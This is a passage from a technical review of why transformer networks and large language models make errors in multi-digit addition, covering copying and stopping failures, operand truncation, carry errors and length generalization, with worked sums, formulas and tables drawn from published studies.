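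These lengths were all within the training range, so unseen positions cannot be the reason. Hard-ALiBi, which limits some heads to a few nearby tokens, loses most of its success at copying when the input contains repetition. In *Repeat After Me* (2024), it had let a transformer trained on at most 50 tokens copy up to 1,000 almost perfectly.

Attention averages values, and the average of identical values is the same whatever the weights. The network therefore can't tell from a run of one letter how far along it is. Guo and colleagues proved a stronger result under limited numerical precision for networks with no positional encoding and for some versions of ALiBi. Once a run is long enough, adding another copy of the letter doesn't change the next prediction. A network that has copied the whole run correctly must then keep writing the same letter.

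The method in the last row rotates the values, which lets the network record each position's distance from a start marker as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. The combination of remainders repeats every 5,005 places. The networks evidently used these remainders to track position, because they copied almost perfectly up to length 5,000, but their accuracy on random strings fell to 0.0035 at length 5,008.

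None of these experiments involved addition. They suggest that dropped digits are likely in sums with long runs or repeated blocks, and less likely when large models add random numbers, which are easier to copy. But models do make copying errors in arithmetic. Bie and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when it could run code, usually computed sums with a short Python script, and that some of its remaining errors came from miscopying the script's result.

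### Knowing where to stop

A language model ends its answer by emitting a special end-of-sequence token, so stopping is itself a prediction that can go wrong. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of this prediction by training networks to translate commands such as "walk left twice" into sequences of actions. With training outputs of up to 22 actions, a transformer got none of the longer ones right in the median run. When the researchers blocked the end token and cut the output at the correct length, the same kind of network got 53 percent right. With training outputs of up to 40 actions, the figures were 0 and 97 percent. Much of the transformer's apparent inability to produce long outputs therefore came from stopping in the wrong place.

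Training without the end token helped further in most of these tests, though it made no consistent difference in German-to-English translation. Newman and colleagues argue that predicting the end makes a network track absolute position in a way that fails beyond the trained lengths. Most of their analysis concerned LSTMs, an older type of network. Past the trained length, networks that had learned to predict the end token tended to repeat the last token or emit unrelated ones, even when the end token was blocked. An addition model that did the same would write extra digits like those at the end of 52980111. Bie and colleagues call an answer a runaway if it is at least 50 percent longer than the correct one.

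When the leading digit of a sum comes from a carry, leaving it out can be either a carry error or a stopping error. For example, 947265 + 182536 is 1129801. If the network writes the digits in reverse order, the leading 1 comes last, and a network that answers 129801 may have missed the final carry or stopped one digit too soon.

### Operands cut off at the trained length

Some networks ignore every digit beyond the places they trained on. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *It Ain't That Bad*, trained a three-layer network with 10,000 three-digit sums. It added 349 and 705 correctly to get 1054, but it also gave 1054 for 1349 + 2705, where the answer is 4054. They compared the network's outputs for numbers below 10,000 with the formula

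answer = (a mod 1000) + (b mod 1000)

and found them identical throughout. The network's arithmetic was perfect, but it had cut both operands down to three digits.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, extended this to any training length n, with 10ⁿ in place of 1000, for networks with absolute positions. In n-digit training sums, place n + 1 of the answer holds only the final carry, so it is always 0 or 1, and all higher places are 0. Training therefore doesn't teach the network to produce any other digits there. Trained on five-digit sums, such a network should answer the example with 129801, the sum of 47265 and 82536, which is wrong only in the first digit. Trained on four-digit sums, it should answer 9801. In line with this, accuracy in their tests was high for the first four or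 five places, dropped sharply at the next and was near zero for the seventh to ninth.

Shintani found that small networks moving from two-digit to three-digit sums at first treated the hundreds place as a carry flag, its only role in two-digit addition.

The clean cut-off probably depends on how the numbers are laid out. Xu and colleagues padded every number with zeros to a fixed width, so each digit place seen in training kept its position when the numbers got longer. Without padding, the lookup can fail in the ways described in the previous section.

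### Missing digits in longer sums

The most direct evidence from addition comes from Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. They first trained a 14-million-parameter network without positional encoding on short sums. In each later round, the network answered sums one digit longer and then trained on its own answers. In reversed addition, with initial training on sums of 1 to 16 digits, the share of wrong answers that were too short grew over the rounds.

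Dropped digits and wrong digits occur together, so Lee and colleagues used a string-matching algorithm to estimate which errors were which. The dropped digits clustered near the end of the answer, where the highest places are in reversed order. The wrong digits were mostly off by one. Digit-by-digit scoring would have confused the two kinds of error, since every digit written after a dropped one would have been compared with the wrong place.

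In standard order, a network that started with sums of up to 10 digits and trained on all its own answers deteriorated within a few rounds. When Lee and colleagues discarded answers that were too short compared with the longest in the batch, using a threshold of 2, accuracy stayed above 98 percent up to 70 digits. The filter doesn't check whether any digit is correct, so its success suggests that short answers caused much of the deterioration, or at least occurred alongside the other errors.

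Most of these short answers probably did not come from misread operands. If one operand loses a digit, the other still has its full length, so the sum can be at most one digit short, and only when the loss removes the final carry. An answer two or more digits short suggests that the network made an error while writing the answer or stopped too early, unless it shortened both operands.

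## Carry errors: missed and invented carries

In a carry error, the network pairs the right digits in a column but adds the wrong incoming carry. With columns numbered from 0 at the units as before, let r(i) be the raw column sum in column i, c(i) the carry that should come in, and ĉ(i) the carry the network uses. The network then writes:

output digit = (r(i) + ĉ(i)) mod 10

A missed carry (ĉ(i) = c(i) − 1) makes the digit one too low, and an invented carry (ĉ(i) = c(i) + 1) makes it one too high. Digits wrap around, so 9 counts as one below 0.

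### Where the carry goes wrong and where the answer does

When a model misses or invents a carry from one column, the wrong digit appears in the next column to the left. In 347265 + 182536 = 529801, the tens column sums to 10. If the model misses the carry into the hundreds, it answers 529701, in which the tens digit is still correct. The thousands column sums to 9, so it should produce no carry. If the model carries a 1 anyway, the ten-thousands column sums to 13 instead of 12, and the answer is 539801.

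A faulty carry into a column with a raw sum of 9 also makes the next column wrong. Suppose the network misses the carry out of the units. The tens digit then stays at 9 instead of becoming 0, and no carry reaches the hundreds, so the hundreds digit is 7 instead of 8. The answer is 529791, with two digits wrong because of one missed carry.

| Carry error | Answer | Difference from 529801 |
|---|---|---|
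| Missed, out of the units | 529791 | −10 |
| Missed, out of the tens | 529701 | −100 |
| Invented, out of the hundreds | 530801 | +1,000 |
| Invented, out of the thousands | 539801 | +10,000 |
| Missed, out of the units, but only for the tens digit | 529891 | +90 |

If the rest of the sum follows from the faulty carry, the answer is off by exactly a power of ten, however many digits change. The last row is an exception because the tens digit lacks the units' carry, but the network computed the hundreds digit separately and got it right. This can easily happen in standard order, where the network writes the hundreds before the tens. In reversed order, a network that infers each carry from the digits it has already written would infer from the 9 under 6 and 3 that nothing carried, and write 529791.

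### How far carries travel in random sums

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 10 or more and always produce a carry, 45 add up to 8 or less and never produce one, and 10 add up to 9 and produce a carry only if they receive one. In a sum of two random numbers, if p is the chance that a column well to the left of the units produces a carry, then p = 0.45 + 0.10p, which gives p = 0.5.

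So half of all columns send a carry, but few carries go far. Each further column has a one in ten chance of passing the carry on. In a sum of two n-digit numbers, the expected number of carries that start somewhere and pass through at least k more columns is:

0.45 × (n − k) × 0.1ᵏ

A thousand random ten-digit sums should contain about 405 carries that pass through at least one column, 36 that pass through at least two, and 3 that pass through at least three. A model that failed on every carry that passes through three or more columns would still score close to 100 percent on such a test, so anyone who wants to measure performance on long carry chains has to include them deliberately.

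When a network writes the sum from left to right, the next column to the right is enough to determine the incoming carry 90 percent of the time, and the next two columns are enough 99 percent of the time.

### Chains of nines in small networks

The one-layer network in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* fails on carry chains at the length it trained on, so unfamiliar positions cannot be the reason. It adds five-digit numbers in standard order and works out each answer digit independently of the others. According to the paper's pseudocode, its rule for the incoming carry is:

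ĉ(i) = 1 if r(i − 1) ≥ 10, or if r(i − 1) = 9 and r(i − 2) ≥ 10; otherwise 0

This is enough for 45 + 55 = 100 and for the running example, where neither column that sums to 9 has another such column directly to its right. It is not enough for 445 + 555 = 1000, where the carry has to pass through two columns that sum to 9. The network's loss on such sums stayed high, even though the training data contained more of them than random sampling would produce.

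The follow-up paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), reports that the one-layer model answers 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. A rule that uses only the next column gives the same answer, whereas the two-column rule above gives 0001. The trained network may therefore have used the second column less reliably than the pseudocode suggests.

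More practice on hard sums did not reduce the one-layer network's loss, and neither did extra attention heads. The smallest network that did much better had two layers with three heads each. Quirke and colleagues trained 46 small networks, nearly all with two or more layers, on addition, subtraction or both, at lengths of 5 to 15 digits. For addition, they altered some training sums so that randomly chosen columns added up to 9. In unaltered ten-digit data, the deepest class of chains appears in only about 3 sums in 10,000, close to the 2.7 that the formula above gives for a carry passing through at least four columns. Of the 46 networks, 29 made fewer than 10 errors in a million test questions, and the accurate ones could solve sums such as 5555555555 + 4444444448.

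They describe what the accurate networks compute by giving each column one of three values: 1 if it certainly carries, 0 if it certainly does not, and U, for uncertain, if its digits add up to 9. A U takes the value of the nearest column to its right that is not U. In the example, the values from left to right are 0, 1, U, 0, U, 1. The U in the tens becomes 1 because the units carry, and the U in the thousands becomes 0 because the hundreds do not.

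A network may not use the values that can be read from it, so the researchers tested four of the networks by inserting internal activations from one sum into another that differed in the deciding carry. This changed only the answer digit that depended on that carry, while control swaps that left the deciding carry unchanged did not affect that digit. These networks therefore resolve a carry across several columns. Quirke and colleagues do not establish which attention head, if any, selects the deciding column, and they make no claim about large language models.

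### A lookahead of one column

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues argue that general-purpose models use a much simpler rule. To write a digit, the model adds the digits in that column and checks only the next column to the right for a carry. If that next column is enough to determine the carry, the model uses it. Otherwise, the model picks one of the two possible carries at random.

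In the running example, the rule determines every digit except the hundreds and the ten-thousands, because the digits in the column to the right of each add up to 9. It produces 529801, 529701, 539801 and 539701 with equal probability, so it is right one time in four.

The main test used sums of two three-digit numbers, with 100 sums for each of five carry scenarios. These are the accuracies on the hundreds digit, which the models write first:

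| Scenario | Example | Raw sum of the tens | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 8 or less | 100% | 100% |
| Units carry, tens do not | 236 + 125 | 8 or less | 100% | 99% |
| Tens carry by themselves | 252 + 163 | 10 or more | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the units passes through the tens | 246 + 155 | 9 | 77% | 81% |
| Tens add up to 9, nothing carries | 256 + 142 | 9 | 71% | 86% |

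The errors fall almost entirely where the rule predicts them, but the models do better there than they could by following the rule alone. The last two scenarios differ only in the units, which the rule ignores. A model that ignored the units would predict a carry equally often in both. Because a carry is correct only in the first, its scores on the two would add up to 100 percent. Mistral-7B's scores add up to 148 percent and Gemma-7B's to 167, so both models must get some information from the units column, though not enough to be reliable.

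The researchers also trained probes to predict the later answer digits from the models' internal vectors at the point where the models write the first digit. In Mistral and Gemma, the probes identified the tens digit noticeably more often than the units digit, where accuracy stayed below 24 percent. The researchers take this as evidence that the models disregard the units. However, chance accuracy is 10 percent, and a model can have some information about whether the units carry without representing the units digit itself.

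The overall accuracies also match the rule's predictions less closely than the paper suggests. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule gets the first digit right 97.4 percent of the time, assuming that all 19 possible column sums are equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum, and the correct figure is 95 percent. In a later version of the paper, they replaced Gemma-7B with two newer models and called the rule an upper bound on performance. Without a worked example in the prompt, Gemma-2-2B scored 92.2 percent and Mistral-7B scored 94.0 percent, but Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8 percent, which is above both the original 97.4 percent and the corrected 95 percent.

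The rule predicts more errors with more operands because carries can be larger. With k operands, for k up to 10, the incoming carry can be anything up to k − 1, so the next column alone doesn't determine the carry when its sum ends in one of the k − 1 highest digits. For random digits, this happens 20 percent of the time with three operands and 30 percent with four, which gives expected accuracies of 90 and 85 percent. On the hundreds digit, Mistral-7B scored 88 and 79 percent, and Gemma-7B scored 85 and 83 percent. All four scores are below the predictions, so the limited lookahead can't be the only source of error.

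Llama-3-8B made almost no errors in the five scenarios, since it writes a three-digit answer as a single token. Baeumel and colleagues therefore gave it six-digit sums, which put a token boundary between the thousands and the hundreds. The model did well when the hundreds digits produced a carry on their own. When the carry came from the tens and passed through hundreds digits that summed to 9, as in 111382 + 111634 = 223016, accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply. Longer tokens seem to move the weak point to the boundary between tokens without removing it.

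In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found separate attention heads for carries of different lengths. This result is also hard to reconcile with a fixed limit of one column.

In standard order, only the first wrong digit from the left reliably locates the faulty decision, and the digits after it are harder to interpret. When the models got the first digit of 246 + 155 = 401 wrong, they tended to write 391, not 301. The later version of the paper explains this as an attempt to stay close to the correct value, but column addition also gives 391 if the carry out of the units is missing. The paper's other example, 256 + 142 = 398, came out as 400, which no single carry error produces, because the units digit is also wrong.

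### Carry potential and noise

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead that a model considers all the columns to the right but estimates their total imprecisely. They tested Qwen3-4B, which reads and writes one digit per token, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so no error in their data resulted from an earlier one.

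Their central quantity is the carry potential, the combined value of everything to the right of a column, measured in units of that column:

Φ(i) = r(i − 1)/10 + r(i − 2)/100 + … + r(0)/10ⁱ

The correct carry is the whole-number part of Φ(i). The potential equals the sum of the parts of the operands to the right of the column, divided by the column's place value. For the hundreds in the example, 65 + 36 = 101, so the potential is 1.01 and the carry is 1. For the ten-thousands, 7265 + 2536 = 9801, so the potential is 0.9801 and the carry is 0.

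The model's estimate is the true potential plus a random error ε, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Rounding the estimate down gives the carry it uses:

ĉ(i) = ⌊Φ(i) + ε⌋

If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the probability of a carry error is:

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

Here Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term is the risk of a missed carry, which Wen and colleagues call leakage, and the second is the risk of an invented carry, which they call hallucination. Errors should be common where the potential is near a whole number and rare halfway between whole numbers. The formula overstates the risk just above Φ = 0, because a carry of −1 does not exist.

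Qwen3-4B's errors followed this pattern. The error rate peaked around potentials of 1 and 2 and was lowest around 1.5. The best fit had σ ≈ 0.05, and the curve accounted for 80 percent of the variance in the error rates (R² = 0.80). The fit includes only digits that were off by one. With that noise level, the formula gives these risks for the running example:

| Column | Right-hand parts | Carry potential | Correct carry | Risk of a carry error |
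|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tens | 5 + 6 = 11 | 1.1 | 1 | 2% |
| Hundreds | 65 + 36 = 101 | 1.01 | 1 | 42% |
| Thousands | 265 + 536 = 801 | 0.801 | 0 | below 0.01% |
| Ten-thousands | 7265 + 2536 = 9801 | 0.9801 | 0 | 35% |
| Hundred-thousands | 47265 + 82536 = 129801 | 1.29801 | 1 | below 0.01% |

The real risks may well be lower in a sum of two numbers, because the noise level comes from sums of three numbers and rose with the number of operands, to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. The same pattern of peaks appeared in Qwen3-8B on twelve-digit numbers, with a noise level of 0.05, and in Gemma-3-4B on ten-digit numbers, with a noise level of 0.07. The first and last digits of the answer deviated from this pattern.

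The two risky columns in the table are each to the left of a close carry, a column whose full sum is 9 or 10. When two numbers are added, a close carry always puts the next column's potential between 0.9 and 1.1. Bie and colleagues found that large commercial models also make many of their errors at close carries, largely independently of one another.

An intervention supports the idea that the model represents something like a continuous potential. Wen and colleagues found a direction in Qwen3-4B's last layer that corresponds to a larger carry, and shifted the model's activations along it in individual cases. In a case with a potential of 1.96, where the model had invented a carry, a shift of about 0.1 switched the output to the correct digit. Cases with potentials of 1.62 and 2.36, which the model had answered correctly, needed shifts of about 0.5 to switch.

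### Is the carry really the weak part?

Of the 705 errors Qwen3-4B made at the fifth digit of the answer, 657 (93 percent) were off by one. As calculated earlier, only about 55 percent of random misreads would look off by one when grading stops at the first wrong digit.

Wen and colleagues also trained one probe to read the raw column sum from the last layer and another to read the carry potential. They replaced the model's digit wherever it differed from the digit that these two readings implied.

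| Raw column sum | Carry | Digits right | Wrong digits repaired | Right digits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Probe | 86.7% | 42.3% | 93.9% |
| Probe | True value | 96.0% | 69.3% | 99.0% |
| True value | Probe | 90.5% | 65.4% | 94.6% |

Wen and colleagues conclude that the noisy carry potential is the main bottleneck, because supplying the true carry helps more than supplying the true raw sum (96.0 against 90.5 percent). The test is weaker evidence for this than those figures suggest. The procedure replaced every digit that disagreed with the one the readings implied, so the 96.0 percent measures how often the raw-sum probe was right, and the 90.5 percent how often the carry probe was. On digits that the model had got wrong, the two probes were almost equally good, repairing 69.3 and 65.4 percent. Most of the difference comes from digits that were already right, which the carry probe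 made wrong more often. This may be partly because the carry probe had to estimate a continuous quantity. A probe trained directly on the whole-number carry did better, at 96.8 percent against 92.1 for the rounded potential.

Some errors do not come from the carry. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues trained a probe to identify the exact raw sum, from 0 to 27, on a set in which half of the model's digits were wrong. The probe was right 89 percent of the time, and they took this as a sign that a minority of errors come from a faulty column sum. When they used the probe to sort the errors by whether the raw sum was correct, those with a correct sum lay close to the boundary between two neighbouring digits, while the others were scattered among more distant digits with no single pattern.

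They describe the scattered errors as failures of local calculation, but a misread operand digit would also produce a wrong raw sum. The 48 errors that were not off by one give a rough idea of how many misreads there could be. If all 48 came from random misreads, and 55 percent of random misreads look like carry errors, there would be about 107 misreads in total, or 15 percent of the 705 errors.

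The noise could also begin when the model looks up the digits. Wen and colleagues suggest it comes partly from attention spreading too thinly over long inputs. If an attention head fetched a blend of the right digit and its neighbours, the carry potential would be imprecise, and the resulting mistake would look like a carry error even though the fault lay in finding the digits.

The account does not extend to multiplication, at least in small models. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) fitted the same curve to Qwen3.5-2B's errors on products of two-digit numbers, and it did worse than a flat line (R² = −1.74). Carry potentials in these products can reach 17, and the model has to calculate several partial products before adding them. In the tens column, 93 percent of the wrong digits had the same parity as the correct digit, whereas an error of one carry would always change the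 parity.

### Sums that would tell lookahead from noise

Peaks near whole numbers are consistent with a fixed lookahead. With three operands, a one-column rule cannot determine the carry when the next column's sum ends in 8 or 9, which happens only at potentials within 0.2 of a whole number. Its errors would therefore also peak near whole numbers, but the peaks would be wider.

The two accounts disagree about particular sums, though. Changing only the last two digits of the operands in the running example is enough to separate them. The table gives the predicted error rate for the hundreds digit, with σ = 0.05 for the noise:

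| Sum | Raw sum of the tens | Potential entering the hundreds | One-column lookahead | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 347265 + 182536 = 529801 | 9 | 1.01 | 50% | 42% |
| 347260 + 182540 = 529800 | 10 | 1.00 | 0% | 50% |
| 347269 + 182529 = 529798 | 8 | 0.98 | 0% | 34% |
| 347260 + 182530 = 529790 | 9 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 347269 + 182539 = 529808 | 9 | 1.08 | 50% | 5% |

The original sum can't distinguish the two accounts, since both predict frequent errors on it. The most informative sums are those where the next column adds up to exactly 10 and is followed by zeros. A one-column rule always gets these right, while under the noise account they are the hardest carries. The predictions are reversed for sums where the next column adds up to 9 and is followed by zeros.

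Baeumel and colleagues did not sort their sums this finely, but the noise formula can still be applied to their two difficult scenarios. With σ = 0.05 and otherwise random digits, it predicts 69 percent accuracy when a carry passes through the tens and 76 percent when the tens add up to 9 and nothing carries. Mistral-7B scored 77 and 71 percent and Gemma-7B 81 and 86 percent, closer to these predictions than to the 50 percent expected from guessing. In the other three scenarios, the formula predicts at most about 3 errors in 100 sums, too few to distinguish from the 0 or 1 that occurred. The noise level comes from a different model and a harder task, so the comparison shows only that graded uncertainty fits these results at least as well as a sharp limit.

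Longer chains would test for a deeper fixed limit. A rule that uses two columns, like the one-layer network's, makes no errors until two columns of 9 occur in a row, and then misses every carry that passes through both. Noise produces no such jump, because a single 9 can already bring the potential within 0.01 of a whole number, where the error rate is above 40 percent, and further nines can only raise that rate towards 50 percent.

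## Where small models go wrong beyond their training length

Two studies of small transformers point to different causes of errors on sums longer than any in training. In 2023, Jelassi and colleagues found that their networks' failures involved carries. In a 2024 study of how robust length generalization is, Zhou and colleagues found that networks added digits next to the correct ones instead. Their most successful networks made errors about as often with carries as without.

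### From five digits to twenty

Jelassi and colleagues trained encoders, which are transformers in which each token can attend to both earlier and later tokens. The encoders predict all the digits of the answer in a single pass, so no digit can depend on one already written. They were trained on numbers of at most five digits, each placed at the left end of a field as wide as the longest test number, with blanks filling the rest. In a six-digit field, 47265 + 82536 becomes 47265_ + 82536_, and the answer also starts at the left.

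The table gives the percentage of longer sums that five of the networks each got right. A universal transformer applies the same layer repeatedly instead of learning separate weights for each layer.

| Network | Positions | 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, large | Absolute | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary, base size | Relative, in the keys | 100 | 99.9 | 97.2 | 21.3 |
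| Universal, large | Relative, in the keys | 100 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 18.2 |
| Universal, base size | Relative, in the keys | 92.1 | 70.6 | 31.2 | 0.1 |
| Universal, base size | Relative, in keys and queries | 99.7 | 22.5 | 0 | 0 |

No network with absolute positions did better than the one shown. Its score of 3.1 percent may overstate how well it added six-digit numbers, because if the test numbers were random numbers below a million, as the paper's notation suggests, 1 percent of the pairs contained no six-digit number. The best scores with relative positions were 98.3 percent at 15 digits and 21.3 percent at 20 digits, but they came from different networks. Relative positions did not guarantee success, as the last row shows.

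To analyze errors, Jelassi and colleagues used another network, a mid-sized universal transformer with relative positions that got 57 percent of 20-digit sums right. Almost all its failures were on sums with at least three carries, at least two of them consecutive. Additional carries beyond those thresholds made no difference. Wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits, which were concentrated in the two highest places. The count of errors by place covers only answers with exactly one wrong digit, so it leaves out any carry error that spread to a second column.

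### The same test without carries

In the carry-free control described earlier, base-size universal transformers got these percentages of sums right:

| Positions | 5 digits | 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 100 | 5.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative, in the keys | 100 | 97.5 | 90.5 | 86.2 | 78.1 |

The network with absolute positions got the five leftmost digits right, which were the places it had trained on, and failed on the rest. Adding 347265 and 182536 without carrying gives 429791, so such a network should write 42979 and then get the last digit wrong. Random guessing would get that digit right about 10 percent of the time. The network did worse, perhaps because the sixth place was blank in every training answer.

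The networks of Xu and colleagues got the lowest places right, because zeros in front of short numbers put those places in familiar positions. Jelassi and colleagues put blanks after the numbers, so the highest places were in familiar positions and their networks got those right. Both sets of networks failed to use new positions, which caused errors at the start of the answer with leading zeros and at the end with trailing blanks.

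With relative positions, the network still got 22 percent of 20-digit sums wrong when there were no carries, so carrying cannot be the only difficulty there either. The same type of network scored 78.1 percent without carries and 0.1 percent on ordinary 20-digit addition. Carries may not account for the whole difference, because the control without carries had ten times as many training examples (50,000 instead of 5,000) and also removed something besides the carries.

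In ordinary addition, a carry out of the highest column makes the answer one digit longer. Because the answers start at the left, that extra digit pushes all the others one place to the right. The second digit of 347265 + 182536 = 529801 comes from the 4 and the 8, but the second digit of 947265 + 182536 = 1129801 comes from the 9 and the 1. For each output place, the network therefore has to determine whether the highest column carries before it can choose which column to add. If it gets that carry wrong, it could use the wrong digits anywhere in the answer. Without carries, the answer is always as long as the operands, so this problem doesn't arise.

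### How common carries are in any long sum

If almost all sums involve several carries, the fact that almost all failures do too is little evidence that carries cause the failures. The base rates are easy to calculate because carries in random sums form a Markov chain, as *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix* (2008) explains. Whether a column sends a carry depends on the columns to its right only through the carry it receives. In a random sum of two numbers, a column sends a carry with probability 0.55 if it receives one and 0.45 if it does not.

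Let z be the probability that the columns so far contain no two adjacent carries and that the latest column sends none. Let y be the same probability when the latest column does send one. Each further column changes them to:

z′ = 0.55z + 0.45y

y′ = 0.45z

Starting from z = 1 and y = 0, the total z + y after 20 columns is 0.0145. Similar calculations give the other rates for random 20-digit sums:

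| Property of the sum | Share of sums |
|---|---|
| At least three carries | 99.93% |
| Carries out of two adjacent columns | 98.5% |
| A carry that passes through a column with raw sum 9 | 60% |

A network whose errors had nothing to do with carries would therefore also fail almost exclusively on sums with at least three carries, including two in a row. Suppose it got 57 percent of 10,000 random sums right. Of its 4,300 failures, about 3 would have fewer than three carries and about 62 would have no adjacent ones. Finding carries in almost all failures is thus compatible with any cause. If Jelassi and colleagues had found that almost all failures contained a carry passing through a column whose digits sum to 9, that would have been evidence of carry errors, since 40 percent of sums contain no such carry.

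The researchers also plotted accuracy against the number of carries, which is the better comparison because it shows how often the network fails at each number of carries. A drop at three carries would suggest that carries matter. However, only about 7 sums in a random test set of 10,000 have fewer than three carries, so the low end of the plot includes very few sums unless the researchers add more. The comparison for adjacent carries is more reliable because about 145 sums have none.

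The flat part of the plot is evidence against the simplest carry explanation, that every carry has the same independent risk of error. If that were true, a network with 57 percent accuracy overall should get about 75 percent of sums with five carries right and a little over 40 percent of those with fifteen, but Jelassi and colleagues saw no such decline. A fault in one particular carry, such as the one out of the highest column, would fit better because its risk would not depend on the number of other carries.

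The errors in the highest places are also hard to explain by trouble with carrying in general. Carries are almost equally common in all columns except the last few on the right, so such trouble should spread errors evenly across the answer, with only about 10 percent in the top two of 20 places. Something about the left end of the number must make it harder, either deciding whether the answer has an extra digit or finding the digits there.

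### Adding the digits next door

Zhou and colleagues used decoders, which write one token at a time as language models do. They reversed both the operands and the answer, so the running example becomes 562743+635281=108925. They trained networks on up to 10 digits and found that, in errors on 11-digit additions, the networks had often added digits adjacent to the correct ones. They don't give a rate for this, and their description fits both reading a neighbouring digit in a single column and shifting a whole operand.

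Such errors could arise from the layout. With no padding, the distance back to the matching digit of the second operand equals the length of the operands, so a head that has learned to look at most 10 places back will read the digit of the next higher column in an 11-digit sum. In the running example, a network trained on five digits would add the 7 in the thousands to the 8 in the ten-thousands instead of to the matching 2. This would shift the whole operand if it happened at every step, or cause neighbour reads if it happened only occasionally. Zhou and colleagues did not test this mechanism.

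Researchers tried to remove the pairing problem by interleaving the operands, so that the two digits of each column stood side by side. With the units first, operands ending in 265 and 536 would begin 56, 63, 25. Networks still failed on longer sums, but now they wrote column sums one place away from where they belonged. Interleaving ensured that the network added two digits from the same column (s = t in the offset notation), but the network still had to work out which column came next. The misalignment error had therefore become a position error. Since interleaving leaves the carries unchanged, this is good evidence that finding the column was the problem.

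### Index hints

An index hint is a symbol in front of each digit that marks its column. The idea comes from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), and Zhou and colleagues made it part of their recipe. With letters as hints, and leaving out the padding, the running example becomes:

a5b6c2d7e4f3 + a6b3c5d2e8f1 = a1b0c8d9e2f5

To add the thousands, the network writes d, finds the two earlier d's and reads the digits that follow them, 7 and 2. An induction head can do this by matching content, so the distance to the operands no longer matters. The network only has to learn that d comes after c. In training, each sum used a run of consecutive symbols starting at a random point in an ordered set of 102. A network trained on at most 40 digits could therefore learn the whole set, and a 100-digit sum would contain no new symbols.

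Zhou and colleagues removed the hints from networks with four types of positional encoding and kept the best of ten training runs for each. None generalized to longer sums, and those trained on up to 40 digits were unreliable even at the lengths they had trained on. Accuracy at 40 digits was poor with no positional encoding and with FIRE, the encoding that worked best with hints. With rotary encoding and KerpleLog, another relative encoding, accuracy was moderate at 40 digits and fell on longer sums. Unseen positions cannot explain failures at trained lengths, so the hints must have helped with something that was already difficult at those lengths.

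The ablation does not isolate the pairing of operand digits, though. Hints in the answer also show how many columns the network has written, which helps it avoid skipping one or stopping early. They could also make the carry easier by helping the network find the previous column.

Even with both FIRE and hints, networks trained on sums of up to 10 digits did not generalize to longer sums at all. Training on up to 20 digits extended the range to 25, and training on up to 30 extended it to 45. The best network trained on up to 40 digits was right on more than 98 percent of 100-digit sums.

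### Scattered errors at a hundred digits

The network that reached 100 digits had about 25 million parameters and trained on 30 million sums. FIRE computes its attention scores from the distance between two tokens relative to the query token's position, so the values stay in the same range as the input grows. In training, Zhou and colleagues also drew the position numbers at random from a larger range than the tests needed, to prevent the network from relying on particular positions or distances.

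Even this recipe depended heavily on chance. Ten networks with different initial weights all reached nearly the same training loss and were perfect at the trained lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) describes these experiments as ranging from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits in some runs to 0 percent at 90 digits in others.

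Zhou and colleagues divided the errors into those with and without a carry, found almost equal numbers, and concluded that carries are not a major obstacle. They must have counted individual columns or used specially constructed sums, because long random sums almost always contain a carry. Even at 50 digits, only about one sum in ten trillion has none. If they counted columns, the even split means that columns with an incoming carry are no more error-prone than columns without one, since half the columns in a long random sum receive a carry.

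But an even split does not rule out carry errors, because a network that made only carry errors would also produce one if it missed and invented carries equally often. Close carries would make a better test. They occur in 19 percent of columns in random sums, so if far more than 19 percent of the errors fell immediately to the left of a close carry, the carry would be the likely cause.

The number of wrong digits is also less informative than it seems, because a low number mainly indicates that a network is close to success. Leaving out two runs with accuracy near zero, Zhou and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of wrong answers at 100 digits had a single wrong digit. If each digit went wrong independently, a network with 98 percent of its answers right would have a single wrong digit in 99 percent of its wrong answers. That share would stay above 90 percent as long as accuracy was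 above about 82 percent, and it would still be about three quarters at 57 percent, the accuracy of the network that Jelassi and colleagues analyzed.

In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), an ordinary transformer trained on sums of one to eight digits was perfect at those lengths. At nine digits it got only 58.6 percent of the answer tokens right, even though the test supplied the correct preceding tokens at every step.

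Averaged over ten runs, the errors at 100 digits were spread fairly evenly over all digit places. Individual networks sometimes failed more often at particular places, but averaging hides this when the places differ between runs. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the scattered errors may come from attention glitches, in which attention occasionally fails to fetch the right token. If so, they are lookup errors that occur despite the hints.

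The other encodings failed more systematically. Networks using them could not identify where the addition started or ended, and stopped too early. These position errors would not appear in an analysis of the best recipe alone.

Neither study reports how far off the wrong digits were, which would have been the most useful measurement to add for telling carry errors from misreads.

### How both results could be right

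The two studies examined networks that had different problems left to solve:

| | Jelassi and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues, short training | Zhou and colleagues, best recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest training sums | 5 digits | 10 digits | 40 digits |
| Test length analyzed | 20 digits | 11 digits | 100 digits |
| Clue to the right column | Fixed distance, apart from the extra leading digit | Distance that grows with length | Matching hints |
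| Order of writing | All digits at once | Units first | Units first |
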